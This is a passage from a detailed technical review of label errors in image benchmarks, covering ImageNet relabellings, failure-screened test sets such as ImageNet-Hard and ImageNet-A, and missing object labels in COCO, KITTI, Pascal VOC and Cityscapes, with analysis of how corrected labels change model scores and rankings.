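The original label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which together contain 6,036 images, or about 12%. Multi-label images make up 33.3%. That share depends heavily on the rule about small objects, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to having labelled exhaustively at first.

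The error rate depends on how the classes are defined, and the team redefined some of them. When a class name did not match its images, they preferred to rename the class rather than discard the images. Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image in the class "canoe" shows a kayak, so renaming the class "kayak" makes 50 wrong labels correct.

The effect is easy to measure for four classes from the weasel family. An expert checked their 200 validation images for Kisel and colleagues and found 73 correct labels: 22 for weasels, 34 for minks, 16 for polecats and one for black-footed ferrets. The team later renamed the last class "domestic ferret", which made 40 of its labels right and the label on the one real black-footed ferret wrong. The total number of correct labels rose to 112, although the identifications of the animals stayed the same. The specialists recruited by Luccioni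 and Rolnick would still count those 40 labels as errors, because they judged the images by species.

### Where the accuracy gains come from

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the image's new labels or a class with the same meaning. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, answered in its own words, and a program matched each answer to the nearest class name. Its score rose from 72.5% on the original labels to 77.6% on the new ones. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet and the best of the ten, went from 91.33% to 91.38%.

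These changes combine two effects: the new labels correct mistakes, and the new scoring accepts several answers for many images. To separate them, we need to know how often each model repeats a wrong label, which is the quantity m in the formula for measured accuracy. We can calculate this from the March 2026 study. EVA-02's answer was correct under the original labels on 90.1% of the images, but correct under both the original and the new labels on only 84.4%. The 5.8-point difference must come entirely from the 2,972 images whose original label the annotators had replaced, because on the other images an answer that matched the original label still counted as correct. EVA-02 therefore repeated the wrong label on 61% of those 2,972 images. The same calculation gives 38% for GPT-4o.

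If EVA-02 behaves the same way on the full set, and GPT-5.4 repeats wrong labels as often as GPT-4o did, the August results break down like this:

| | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original labels | 72.5% | 91.3% |
| Lost by repeating wrong labels | −3.3 points | −5.2 points |
| Gained by naming a correct class where the original label was wrong | +3.8 points | +2.9 points |
| Gained by naming another correct class where the original label was right | +4.6 points | +2.4 points |
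| Accuracy on the new labels | 77.6% | 91.4% |

On this estimate, correcting the labels raised GPT-5.4's score by only half a point, and most of its improvement came from accepting several answers. The split is uncertain because GPT-5.4 may not repeat errors as often as GPT-4o. Depending on the true rate, the gain from accepting several answers could be from 1.3 to 6.1 points. For EVA-02, correcting the labels raised the score by at most 0.05 points, whatever rate we assume.

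EVA-02 made few apparent mistakes under the original labels, and the new labels accept about 60% of them, compared with about 30% of GPT-5.4's. It still gains least, because it loses almost as many points for answers that matched wrong labels as it gains for answers that are now accepted. It had learned many of the same errors from ImageNet's training labels. It had also learned to choose the object that the label tends to name, so it gains less when the scoring accepts other objects in the image.

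The 1,886 images without an ImageNet class support the same conclusion. Comparing the models' original scores with and without these images shows that EVA-02 gave the original label on about 75% of them and GPT-5.4 on about 40%. Some of these answers may be right, if the annotators overlooked an object. But if the annotators were mostly right, EVA-02 has learned to reproduce labels that don't describe the picture.

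EVA-02 still ranks first on the new labels, though its lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. The order changes more in the middle of the table, where EfficientNetV2, another model trained on ImageNet, falls from third place to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP 2.

Accepting any of several labels makes the test easier, so Volkov and colleagues also scored models with only one right answer. They cropped 38,628 regions from the images, each containing exactly one labelled object. On these crops, the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 78.9% and EVA-02 scored 77.8%. This comparison removes the advantage of knowing which object the original label would name, but cropping also changes the images, which may lower the accuracy of models trained on whole images more than that of others.

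### Suggestions, species and unfinished checks

The annotators did not know which model had made a suggestion, but a suggested class can still influence them, which could favour the model that suggested it and others like it. GPT-4o's agreement with the labels on the 1,894 reviewed images rose from 34% to 55% once reviewers had seen its answers. Some of that increase reflects real corrections, but we cannot tell from the study how much. Still, GPT-4o already led EVA-02 on these images before the review, by 38% to 27% in the study's main comparison, so its suggestions can't explain that lead.

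The project page, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K* by the Visual Recognition Group at CTU Prague, lists only one wildlife expert besides the seven annotators. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that annotators relying on online references may miss differences between species, and that a mistake in a shared definition affects every image containing that class.

A rough comparison suggests that they did miss some errors. In March, the team had counted 4,317 wrong labels in the first 625 classes, or 13.8%. If that number has not changed since, the remaining 375 classes, which include most of the difficult animals, have an error rate of about 9%. The specialists found an error rate of 12.3% in the wildlife classes. The two sets of classes are not identical, and renamed classes must explain part of the difference, but non-experts accepting the wrong species could also explain some of it.

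The labels were also still changing. The share of images with no ImageNet class fell from 4.7% in an earlier release of *ReImageNet*, according to its dataset card, to 3.8% in August. That is a net drop of about 450 images, or roughly a fifth of the category. The share of multi-label images changed less, from 32.7% to 33.3%.

### Is the error rate 11%, 12% or 16%?

Guo used ReImageNet in November 2026 and counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong, compared with 12% in the August count. The main difference is that Guo excluded images with an object marked "Not sure", about 2% of the total. That left 48,912 images, of which 5,410 had a wrong label. The dataset stores "Not sure" as −1, which can never match an original label, so a simple count may treat many of these images as errors. This probably accounts for most of the 626 additional errors in the August total. The error rate would be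 10.8% if all the uncertain images had correct labels and 13.0% if none did. By ReImageNet's definitions, 11% to 12% is a sensible estimate.

ReaL, the relabelling in which crowd workers judged classes suggested by models, gives a higher figure of 15.7%. Guo compared the two relabellings on the 48,912 images:

| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
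| Wrong according to ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Given how often each finds an error, they would agree on 77% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.39. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong according to at least one relabelling, 31% are wrong according to both.

Much of the disagreement comes from the 3,163 images that have no ReaL label because its raters accepted none of the suggested classes. Guo counts all of these as errors. Without them, ReaL's error rate would be 9.7%, slightly below ReImageNet's. But ReaL could not find errors in about half of the images, because Beyer and colleagues kept the original labels on those without human review.

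ReImageNet is probably more reliable than ReaL on individual images. ReaL replaced the original label with a single different one on 3,583 images. GPT-5.4's answers matched ReaL's labels on 38% of these and ReImageNet's on 58%. This comparison is not decisive, because part of the difference comes from ReImageNet accepting more answers per image, and model suggestions influenced both sets of labels.

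The choice between ReaL and ReImageNet makes little difference to overall scores. GPT-5.4 scores 77.5% on ReaL and 77.6% on ReImageNet, and EVA-02 scores 91.4% on both. The two relabellings leave out different images, but their disagreements largely cancel out in the average. Researchers who only want a model's overall accuracy could have used ReaL since 2020 and reached nearly the same numbers. ReImageNet's more careful labels matter most to researchers who study particular mistakes or build a test from the images that models get wrong.

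## ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A: wrong labels among the images models fail

When the best models come close to a perfect score on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by running one or more models over a pool of labelled images and keeping only those on which the models' answers do not match the labels. They hope this rule, called a failure screen, will find unusual views and half-hidden objects. But it also keeps mislabelled images, because a model that identifies the object correctly will not match a wrong label.

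### Why wrong labels survive a screen

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation set, using ReImageNet to decide which labels are wrong. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the pool, f the share of all images that survive the screen, and c the share of mislabelled images that survive. Mislabelled survivors make up πc of the pool and all survivors make up f, so:

share of survivors with wrong labels = πc / f

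The strictest screen used 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and kept an image only if all 66 got it wrong. It kept 1,892 images, or 3.8%. ReImageNet has a definite answer for 1,833 of them, and 61% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Solving the formula for c gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 0.21, so the screen kept roughly a fifth of the mislabelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones.

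The same calculation works for milder screens:

| Screen | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Mislabelled images kept | Correctly labelled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| At least 50 of 66 models fail | 11.5% | 42% | 43% | 7% |
| All 66 models fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

The strictest rule removes an image if any model predicts its label, so a mislabelled image is removed only if some model makes the same mistake as the label. About four fifths of mislabelled images are removed this way, because the models learned many of ImageNet's errors in training. Like confident learning, this screening therefore probably picks up slips more than systematic errors.

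Another 26% of the surviving images with a definite answer have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 204 images, or 11%, are the kind a benchmark builder wants, with a correct label and a single object that no model recognised.

ReaL puts the share of wrong labels among the surviving images even higher, at 69%. Annotators in both projects saw models' suggestions, so they may have made some of the same mistakes on images where no model predicts the label. But the surviving images would still have a higher error rate than the rest of ImageNet unless about four fifths of the apparent errors were actually correct labels.

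*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) gives label errors a smaller role. At least 10 of the 11 very different models it compared failed on the same 11.5% of the validation images. Meding and colleagues argue that label errors amplify this pattern but do not cause it. However, they identified wrong labels by confident learning, which finds only about three in ten of ImageNet's errors. Guo's 50-of-66 screen keeps the same share of images, and 42% of those have wrong labels. Most are still correctly labelled, so Meding and colleagues are right that correcting the labels would not remove the pattern, but they probably underestimated how much it would shrink.

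### ImageNet-Hard: one person chose what to check

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) screened images from seven ImageNet-style datasets, including sketches and artificially corrupted photographs. The only filter was CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision-language model from OpenAI. The researchers ran it on 324 crops of each image and kept only the images it failed on every crop, which left 13,925.

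The team knew that many of the labels were debatable. They first removed 295 hopeless cases, such as an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author then flagged 3,133 doubtful images among the rest. Three students judged every flagged image, and 38 others judged 50 each. A flagged image stayed only if all three students accepted it, or if two of them and every other student who saw it did. The team removed 2,280 images this way and another 370 from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980.

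These strict rules applied only to the flagged images. If the first author overlooked a wrong label, nobody else checked it. Taesiri and colleagues estimated from their own inspection that 14.7% of the remaining labels were noisy, but in the same paper's datasheet they answered a question about known errors with "To the best of our knowledge, No."

About half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, so Guo could match 5,646 images to their originals and look up the new labels. Of the 5,464 images with a definite answer, 32% have no correct label among those ImageNet-Hard accepts. The share is 33.5% for unchanged photographs and 28.1% for corrupted ones. A lower share for corrupted images makes sense, because snow or blur also causes models to fail on correctly labelled images.

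No relabelling exists for the sketches and other sources, so a volunteer checked 200 of those images. Of the 143 labels the volunteer could judge, 41% were wrong. Combining the two halves gives an error rate of 36% for the whole benchmark, or about 3,950 images. If that is right, the students' review removed at most 37% of the wrong labels, even if all 2,280 images they rejected were mislabelled.

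### ImageNet-A: people chose what to keep

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from new photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, downloaded from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They deleted an image if either of two ResNet-50 networks got it right in any of ten crops, or gave the label a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear images that belonged to only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, 1,452 made the shortlist and the students chose 80. The finished benchmark has 7,500 images.

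Guo's volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 ImageNet-A images they could decide on, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. ImageNet's own error rate is 11.1% overall and 6.5% for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Both figures lie within the interval, so the audit did not detect a higher rate of wrong labels in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet.

ImageNet-Hard kept each image by default and dropped it only if someone doubted it. ImageNet-A included only images that someone had chosen, so students who were unsure about a dragonfly could skip it and take one of the hundreds of others.

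When Guo applied a close copy of ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet's own images of the 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. The filter alone therefore does not explain why ImageNet-A has few wrong labels. The most likely reason is the students' selection of images, though iNaturalist's labels may also have been more accurate to begin with.

AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool a model, showed a similar pattern. Its builders kept a question only if at least two people agreed it was valid. On 10.5% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten annotators agreed on any one answer, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark of the same kind. Guo had predicted the opposite and suggested the validity check as an explanation only after seeing the result.

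### Where the fitted curve fails

Guo also fitted a curve that predicts a screen's error rate from π and f alone. Its simplest version, with both shares written as fractions, is approximately:

predicted share of wrong labels = 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

Halving the number of survivors therefore multiplies the error rate by about 1.4. For the ResNet-50 screen in the table above, the formula gives 28.5%, close to the measured 27.6%. The main version uses slightly different constants for each type of screen. On 394 screens built from models that had played no part in the fit, its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. It did less well on some other tests:

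| Screen | Predicted wrong labels | Measured wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of ImageNet-D, a set of generated images: four models fail | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, 200 possible answers | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| All 66 models fail on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of similar images | 45.7% | 66.7% |

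The first three rows apply the published rules to ImageNet's validation images, not to the released benchmarks.

ImageNet-A's rule lets the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Compared with the same rule applied to all 1,000, this cuts the share of mislabelled images that pass from 30% to 8.5%, and the share of correctly labelled images that pass from 5.3% to 1.9%. Far fewer images pass, but the share of wrong labels among those that pass hardly changes.

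The curve errs in the other direction on CIFAR-10, as it does on ImageNet-V2. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, judged by the crowd's votes, but about half of the 13 to 36 images that the strictest screens keep are mislabelled. The best models almost never fail on a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so wrong labels account for many of their failures.

The formula πc/f is arithmetic and holds for any screen, but the curve only describes how c changed with f for particular models on particular images. A builder with a new pool should therefore check a sample of the survivors instead of relying on the curve. Better filters are unlikely to help, because wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, the oldest of the 66 models, and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate one.

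### How reliable is one auditor?

The volunteer labelled 450 items without seeing any model's answers. Guo had planned to use two annotators but settled on one before the work started. The items included 20 repeats and 30 control images from ImageNet on which ReaL and ReImageNet agree. Half of the control images had wrong labels.

The volunteer marked 126 items (28%) as unclear. They missed 4 of the 14 known errors they gave a verdict on, and flagged none of the 15 correct labels. On the 12 repeated items where they gave a verdict both times, the two verdicts always matched.

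Guo corrects for the missed errors by dividing each observed rate by 1 − 0.29. This raises the estimate from 41% to 57% for ImageNet-Hard's other sources and from 10% to 14% for ImageNet-A. But the 29% miss rate comes from only 14 controls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 55%. The corrected figure of 57% has an interval of 40% to 90%.

No false alarms occurred, but the true false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, because someone who wrongly rejects 18% of correct labels would still have a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. A rate of 10% would be enough to produce the ImageNet-A result even if every label were correct. ImageNet-A's error rate could also be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 unclear images are labelled correctly, to 37%, if none are. The audit is good evidence that ImageNet-A is cleaner than ImageNet-Hard, but it cannot rule out a moderate enrichment of wrong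 labels in ImageNet-A.

Guo also used two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check the labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. The models found 65% of the errors the volunteer reported in ImageNet-Hard's other sources, but only one of the 14 reported in ImageNet-A. The models may have trouble with images chosen to fool models, or the volunteer may have been wrong about some of the 14. A second annotator would have helped settle this.

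The finding for ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half does not depend on the volunteer, because it uses ReImageNet's labels.

### Six datasets that reuse ImageNet's classes

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six derived datasets without relabelling them. They considered only images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. They describe the two models' mistakes as uncorrelated, citing their earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*.

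ImageNet-A has 3,541 such images, and the shared answer differs from the label on 14.80% of them. On ImageNet images of the same classes, the shared answer is wrong for 2.57% of images, according to ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong labels, which gives an estimate of (0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541, or about 433 mislabelled images.

| Dataset | Images | Wrong labels, at least | Share |
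|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, toys and other renditions) | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet (objects with varied viewpoints and backgrounds) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animals with misleading cues) | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |

These are lower bounds only if the two models make the same mistakes as each other equally often on ImageNet and on the derived datasets. That is doubtful for sketches, and more so for ImageNet-A, which consists of images that mislead models. If shared mistakes are more common on the derived datasets, the method counts some of them as label errors.

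Another weakness of the comparison is that the derived datasets generally give one label per image, whereas on ImageNet a shared answer counts as right if it names any labelled object. If both models correctly name a second object, the method may therefore count a correct label as wrong. For ImageNet-V2, the bound probably holds, because a human relabelling that Guo used found 11.9% of the labels wrong. The other figures are better treated as rough estimates.

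### Lenient and strict scoring

How much the wrong labels affect measured accuracy depends on how we score the corrected benchmark. For the feather boa labelled "quill", lenient scoring accepts either answer, while strict scoring accepts only "feather boa". Strict scoring also leaves out images that show no ImageNet class, since no answer could be right.

Guo scored 103 models both ways on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half. The best model improved by 8.0 points under lenient scoring, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under strict scoring it improved by only 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. (The starting point is higher because strict scoring uses fewer images.)

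Under strict scoring, 26% of the model's original mistakes became correct, but 13% of its original successes became mistakes because it had named something that was not in the picture. The model started with more successes than mistakes, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Lenient scoring counts only the gains, because an answer that was correct before cannot become wrong. Strict scoring is therefore the better way to measure how often a model names something in the picture.

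The ranking changes little under either strict or lenient scoring. Under strict scoring, Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, is 0.93 between the old and new rankings, so about one in 29 pairs of models changes order. No top-ten model moves by more than two places. Even under lenient scoring, CLIP ViT-L/14, whose failures defined the benchmark, rises only from 103rd to 101st.

Other conclusions are less stable, such as whether models do better on a hard set than their ordinary ImageNet scores would predict. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, 22 vision-language models fell 3.7 points short of that prediction on average. With corrected labels and lenient scoring, they beat it by 2.1 points. However, the two AI judges supplied the corrections for the images that did not come from ImageNet. On the half with human corrections, the models still fell short, though the gap shrank from 12.5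 points to 8.4.

### Checking the survivors before release

Images that models fail can still make a difficult test if a benchmark builder checks them first. Guo started with the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed, and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled and showing a single class. On average, 36 models not used in the screen scored 22% on the original selection, 44% on the 444 images and 79% on the full validation set. The 444 images are therefore still hard, although about half of the models' apparent errors on the original selection came from wrong labels. The strictest screen left 1,892 images, of which only 41 passed the check.

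In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M, a benchmark of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made mistakes that five reviewers considered obvious. The reviewers also tried to list every valid class for each image, so that later models would not lose points for correct answers missing from the labels. The team then tested four other models, and the best got 42 of the 68 images right. These models gave five answers that the reviewers had not seen before, and the reviewers had to add one of them to the labels because it was correct.

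## COCO, KITTI, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC: objects nobody labelled

An object detection model has to find every object that belongs to one of the dataset's classes, draw a rectangle (a bounding box) around it and name its class. Annotators have to do the same, and they can name the wrong class, draw a poor box or overlook the object completely. Overlooked objects are the hardest to catch. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reviewer can check a class or a box by looking at the existing label, but has to search the whole image again to find a missing one.

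A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with a labelled box of the same class. Overlap is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that either covers, and researchers usually require at least 0.5. To compute the standard score, average precision, they rank a model's detections by confidence and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. Most researchers then average it again over classes and over stricter overlap limits.

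Suppose a picture shows ten apples and annotators labelled eight of them. A detector finds those eight and one of the other two. Its measured precision is 8/9, or 89%, and its measured recall is 100%. With all ten apples labelled, the same detections would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 90%. A missing label therefore lowers measured precision if the detector finds the object and inflates measured recall if it doesn't, so completing the labels can raise or lower a score.

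### How COCO's makers divided the work

COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 classes of object. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk and split the labelling into stages:

1. Eight workers looked at each image and reported which classes it contained. A class counted as present if any one of them reported it.
2. For each of those classes, eight workers marked the individual objects, up to ten each.
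3. One worker outlined each object. Only about a third of the workers passed the training task for this stage.
4. Three other workers checked each outline. If any of them objected, two more looked at it, and the outline needed four votes out of five. Rejected objects went back to be outlined again.

Each outline was therefore drawn by one annotator and then reviewed. Many annotators searched for objects, but they did not vote on what they found, because the makers wanted to miss as little as possible and expected later stages to remove false reports. Lin and colleagues calculate that if each worker has at least a 50% chance of noticing a class, all eight will miss it at most 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). But if each worker has only a 20% chance of noticing a small object in the background, all eight will miss it 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The final check could not catch missed objects, because the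 checkers saw only existing outlines.

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO's object outlines. They found unlabelled apples and doughnuts, and single outlines drawn around several bananas or dogs. They also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, often with different class names, such as "chair" and "couch" for the same armchair. Workers had annotated one class at a time, and no stage of the process compared annotations across classes.

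Some gaps in the labels were deliberate. When an image showed a dense crowd or a truckload of bananas, workers outlined 10 to 15 of the objects and marked the rest as one "crowd" region, which is excluded from scoring.

### Three searches and at least eleven votes

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled COCO's 5,000 validation images and three other datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. The other three are Pascal VOC, which has everyday photographs with 20 classes, and KITTI and Cityscapes, which have street scenes. For Cityscapes, the researchers relabelled the 500 validation images from scratch but only added missing objects to the training images.

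For each image and class, three annotators in turn put a point on every object that nobody had marked yet, with instructions to include anything they were unsure about. One annotator then drew a box for each point, and a second corrected it if necessary. At least 11 annotators voted on the object's class, with "can't solve" as an option. Many objects went through a second round of 11 votes with the classes in random order, and any that received a "can't solve" vote got 11 more. The votes give each object a soft label, like those for whole images in CIFAR-10H. Experts also looked for remaining gaps and merged duplicate boxes.

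The team bought 5,000 hours of work from an Indian labelling company at €4.50 an hour, or €22,500 in total. Each vote took about two seconds, and the full eleven votes on an object took 17 to 21 seconds.

To measure what each set of labels missed, three experts searched 600 images from each dataset, or all 500 validation images for Cityscapes:

| Dataset | Objects, original labels | Objects, new labels | Change | Missed by original labels | Missed by new labels |
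|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels clearly miss fewer objects, but COCO's figures are inconsistent. If the original labels missed 13.1% of the objects and the new ones miss 6.1%, the new labels should contain about 8% more objects, not 40%. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image in their COCO sample, but the new labels average 10.3. The experts probably did not count every object in dense groups. If so, the 13.1% mostly describes objects outside such groups. Only one expert searched each image, so the miss rates are also likely to be too low.

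Three searches also missed objects that the original annotators had found. In COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels, and on review the team accepted two thirds of them as valid. In Pascal VOC they accepted about 95% of such boxes. The team restored an accepted box if most of five further voters agreed on its class, which lowered COCO's miss rate from 6.1% to 3.6%. Anyone who relabels a detection dataset should therefore compare the result with the old labels before discarding them.

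### Omissions or different rules?

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main source of error in all four datasets. They count a box as missing if the new object barely overlaps with any original box, and as misplaced if it overlaps partly but by less than half. They also give counts for large, clear objects only, meaning those at least 40 pixels high on whose class at least 80% of the votes agreed:

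| Dataset | Missing, all | Missing, large and clear | Misplaced, all | Misplaced, large and clear | Wrong class, all | Wrong class, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 16,219 | 2,685 | 7,736 | 3,497 | 254 | 98 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 961 | 7,167 | 2,174 | 1,026 | 479 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 761 | 2,210 | 1,290 | 52 | 25 |
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,229 | 2,385 | 1,318 | 85 | 56 |

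Among large, clear objects, missing labels are more common than misplaced boxes in Cityscapes, but misplaced boxes are more common in COCO, KITTI and Pascal VOC. Some of the boxes counted as misplaced are really missing labels for objects that overlap a labelled neighbour. Unlabelled objects are typically small or doubtful.

Many of the omissions also followed the datasets' own rules. KITTI's makers marked areas with unlabelled objects as "don't care" regions, but the relabelling included objects in these regions too. Of the 22,710 missing boxes, 6,650 are outside them. Excluding small and unclear objects as well leaves 397, equal to 1% of the original labels. KITTI's annotators therefore overlooked very few of the objects they were supposed to label and could easily see.

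COCO's crowd regions have a similar effect, but Penquitt and colleagues do not count the objects inside them separately. The largest increases are for objects that often appear in heaps or rows. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, apples from 239 to 1,186 and books from 1,161 to 3,218. In Cityscapes, whose makers sometimes labelled bicycles as a group, the number of individually labelled bicycles in the validation set rose by 59%.

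Other teams that completed COCO's labels arrived at different totals. Singh and colleagues' total was 40,689 objects in the same 5,000 images, an increase of 11%. Another revision, Sama-COCO, increased the number of labels in the whole dataset by about a quarter. Chachuła, Łyskawa and colleagues note in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) that many of Sama-COCO's additions are very small, and that whether they belong in the dataset depends on the labelling policy. The ReImageNet team had the same problem with the tiny sock in the picture of a fountain. Nobody can say how many labels COCO lacks without a written rule on how small an object may be.

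Wrong classes were rare in the original labels, so eleven votes per object had few to correct and did not measurably reduce their number. An expert checked 200 original labels from each dataset and found 15 definite errors among the 800. In a similar check of 791 objects from the relabelling, the votes clearly contradicted three experts' average judgement 22 times. The difference is well within chance, and the comparison is unfair to the new labels because the team deliberately took half of the objects from those whose proposed class had less than 50% support. In all 22 cases, the experts were confident of a class that had received less than a quarter of the votes. The checks found no cases in which voters strongly supported a class that the experts rejected.

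### How far scores and rankings moved

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on both sets of labels, using only the new objects with at least 80% agreement. The first three in the table are open-vocabulary detectors, which take class names as text and can detect classes they were not specifically trained on. The other three detect only a fixed list of classes.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
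|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO, Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 56.9% to 52.1% with the new labels. Its score hardly changed on large objects (72.6% to 72.9%) but fell from 40.1% to 28.0% on small ones. We would expect this if the new labels mostly add small objects that detectors also miss.

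Singh and colleagues found the opposite on the same images. All fifty detectors they tested scored higher on the corrected labels, one of the best by 7.7 points. But the team scored outlines instead of boxes and had redrawn COCO's coarse outlines more precisely, so detectors no longer lost points for drawing sharp outlines. The ranking also changed in favour of a family of models that draws sharper outlines. Correcting COCO can therefore raise or lower scores, depending on which fault a team corrects.

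Penquitt and colleagues write that model rankings "remain largely stable". Six detectors form 15 pairs per dataset, or 60 across the four datasets, and nine of those 60 reverse order. The description is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only three pairs reverse in total, all of them close. It does not fit KITTI, where Grounding DINO rises from fourth place to first, from 49 points behind RT-DETR to 12 points ahead. On Cityscapes, Grounding DINO rises from fourth to second.

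The reversal on KITTI has to do with how the detectors were trained. The team divided KITTI's labelled images into 5,984 for training and 1,497 for validation, and fine-tuned the three fixed-list detectors on the original labels. These detectors therefore learned KITTI's labelling rules, including which objects to leave out, although they had not seen the test images if the team scored them on the validation images, as the split implies. The three open-vocabulary detectors were not fine-tuned on KITTI, and all of them scored higher against the new labels.

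Penquitt and colleagues interpret the sharp drop in the fine-tuned detectors' scores as a sign that the detectors overfitted and do not generalise to the actual task. But missing objects can't explain the whole drop, because RT-DETR's score also fell from 80.2% to 44.4% on large objects, which KITTI's annotators rarely missed. The team found no official class definitions for KITTI and wrote their own, and the object counts for some classes changed a lot. In the validation images, "person sitting" went from 40 objects to 229 and "truck" from 237 to 433. Average precision weights every class equally, so a change in a rare class can move the score as much as a change in cars.

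When the team trained detectors on the new labels instead, scores rose by 28 to 34 points on the new labels and fell by 36 to 44 on the original ones. The two sets of labels seem to define different tasks. Grounding DINO's improvement is some evidence that the new rules are closer to the ordinary meaning of the class names. The team acknowledge that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels.

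### Voters tend to accept the class they are shown

Before annotators voted on an object's class, they saw a proposed class, the one for which somebody had marked the object. To measure the influence of this proposal, Penquitt and colleagues had 11 annotators label 1,000 objects from each dataset, and from each of COCO's 11 groups of classes, without one. In COCO's kitchen group, which includes cups, bowls and bottles, the proposed class received 90.2% of the votes when annotators saw the proposal and 73.4% when they did not. The difference of 16.8 points means that about 63% of the votes that would have gone to another answer went to the proposal instead.

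The bias was 7.0 points for Pascal VOC and 6.1 for Cityscapes. For KITTI and for people in COCO, the proposed class received slightly fewer votes with the proposal than without. Annotators probably rely on a suggestion when the classes are easily confused, as cups and bowls are, and ignore it when the answer is obvious. The task without proposals also mixed objects of all classes and took about twice as long per answer, so mistakes on that harder task may explain part of the difference.

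Reviewers who see the existing label will probably accept it most readily where it is most likely to be wrong. Penquitt and colleagues corrected the votes afterwards by reducing the proposed class's share, which cut the kitchen bias to 7.2 points. Such a correction works on average but does not identify which votes were mistaken.

### Flagging tools tested on real errors

Several tools apply the idea behind confident learning to object detection by comparing a detector's boxes with the labels to find likely errors. Their makers have often tested them on errors they added themselves. Chachuła and colleagues, for example, report that their tool finds nearly 80% of artificially disturbed boxes with a false-positive rate below 10%.

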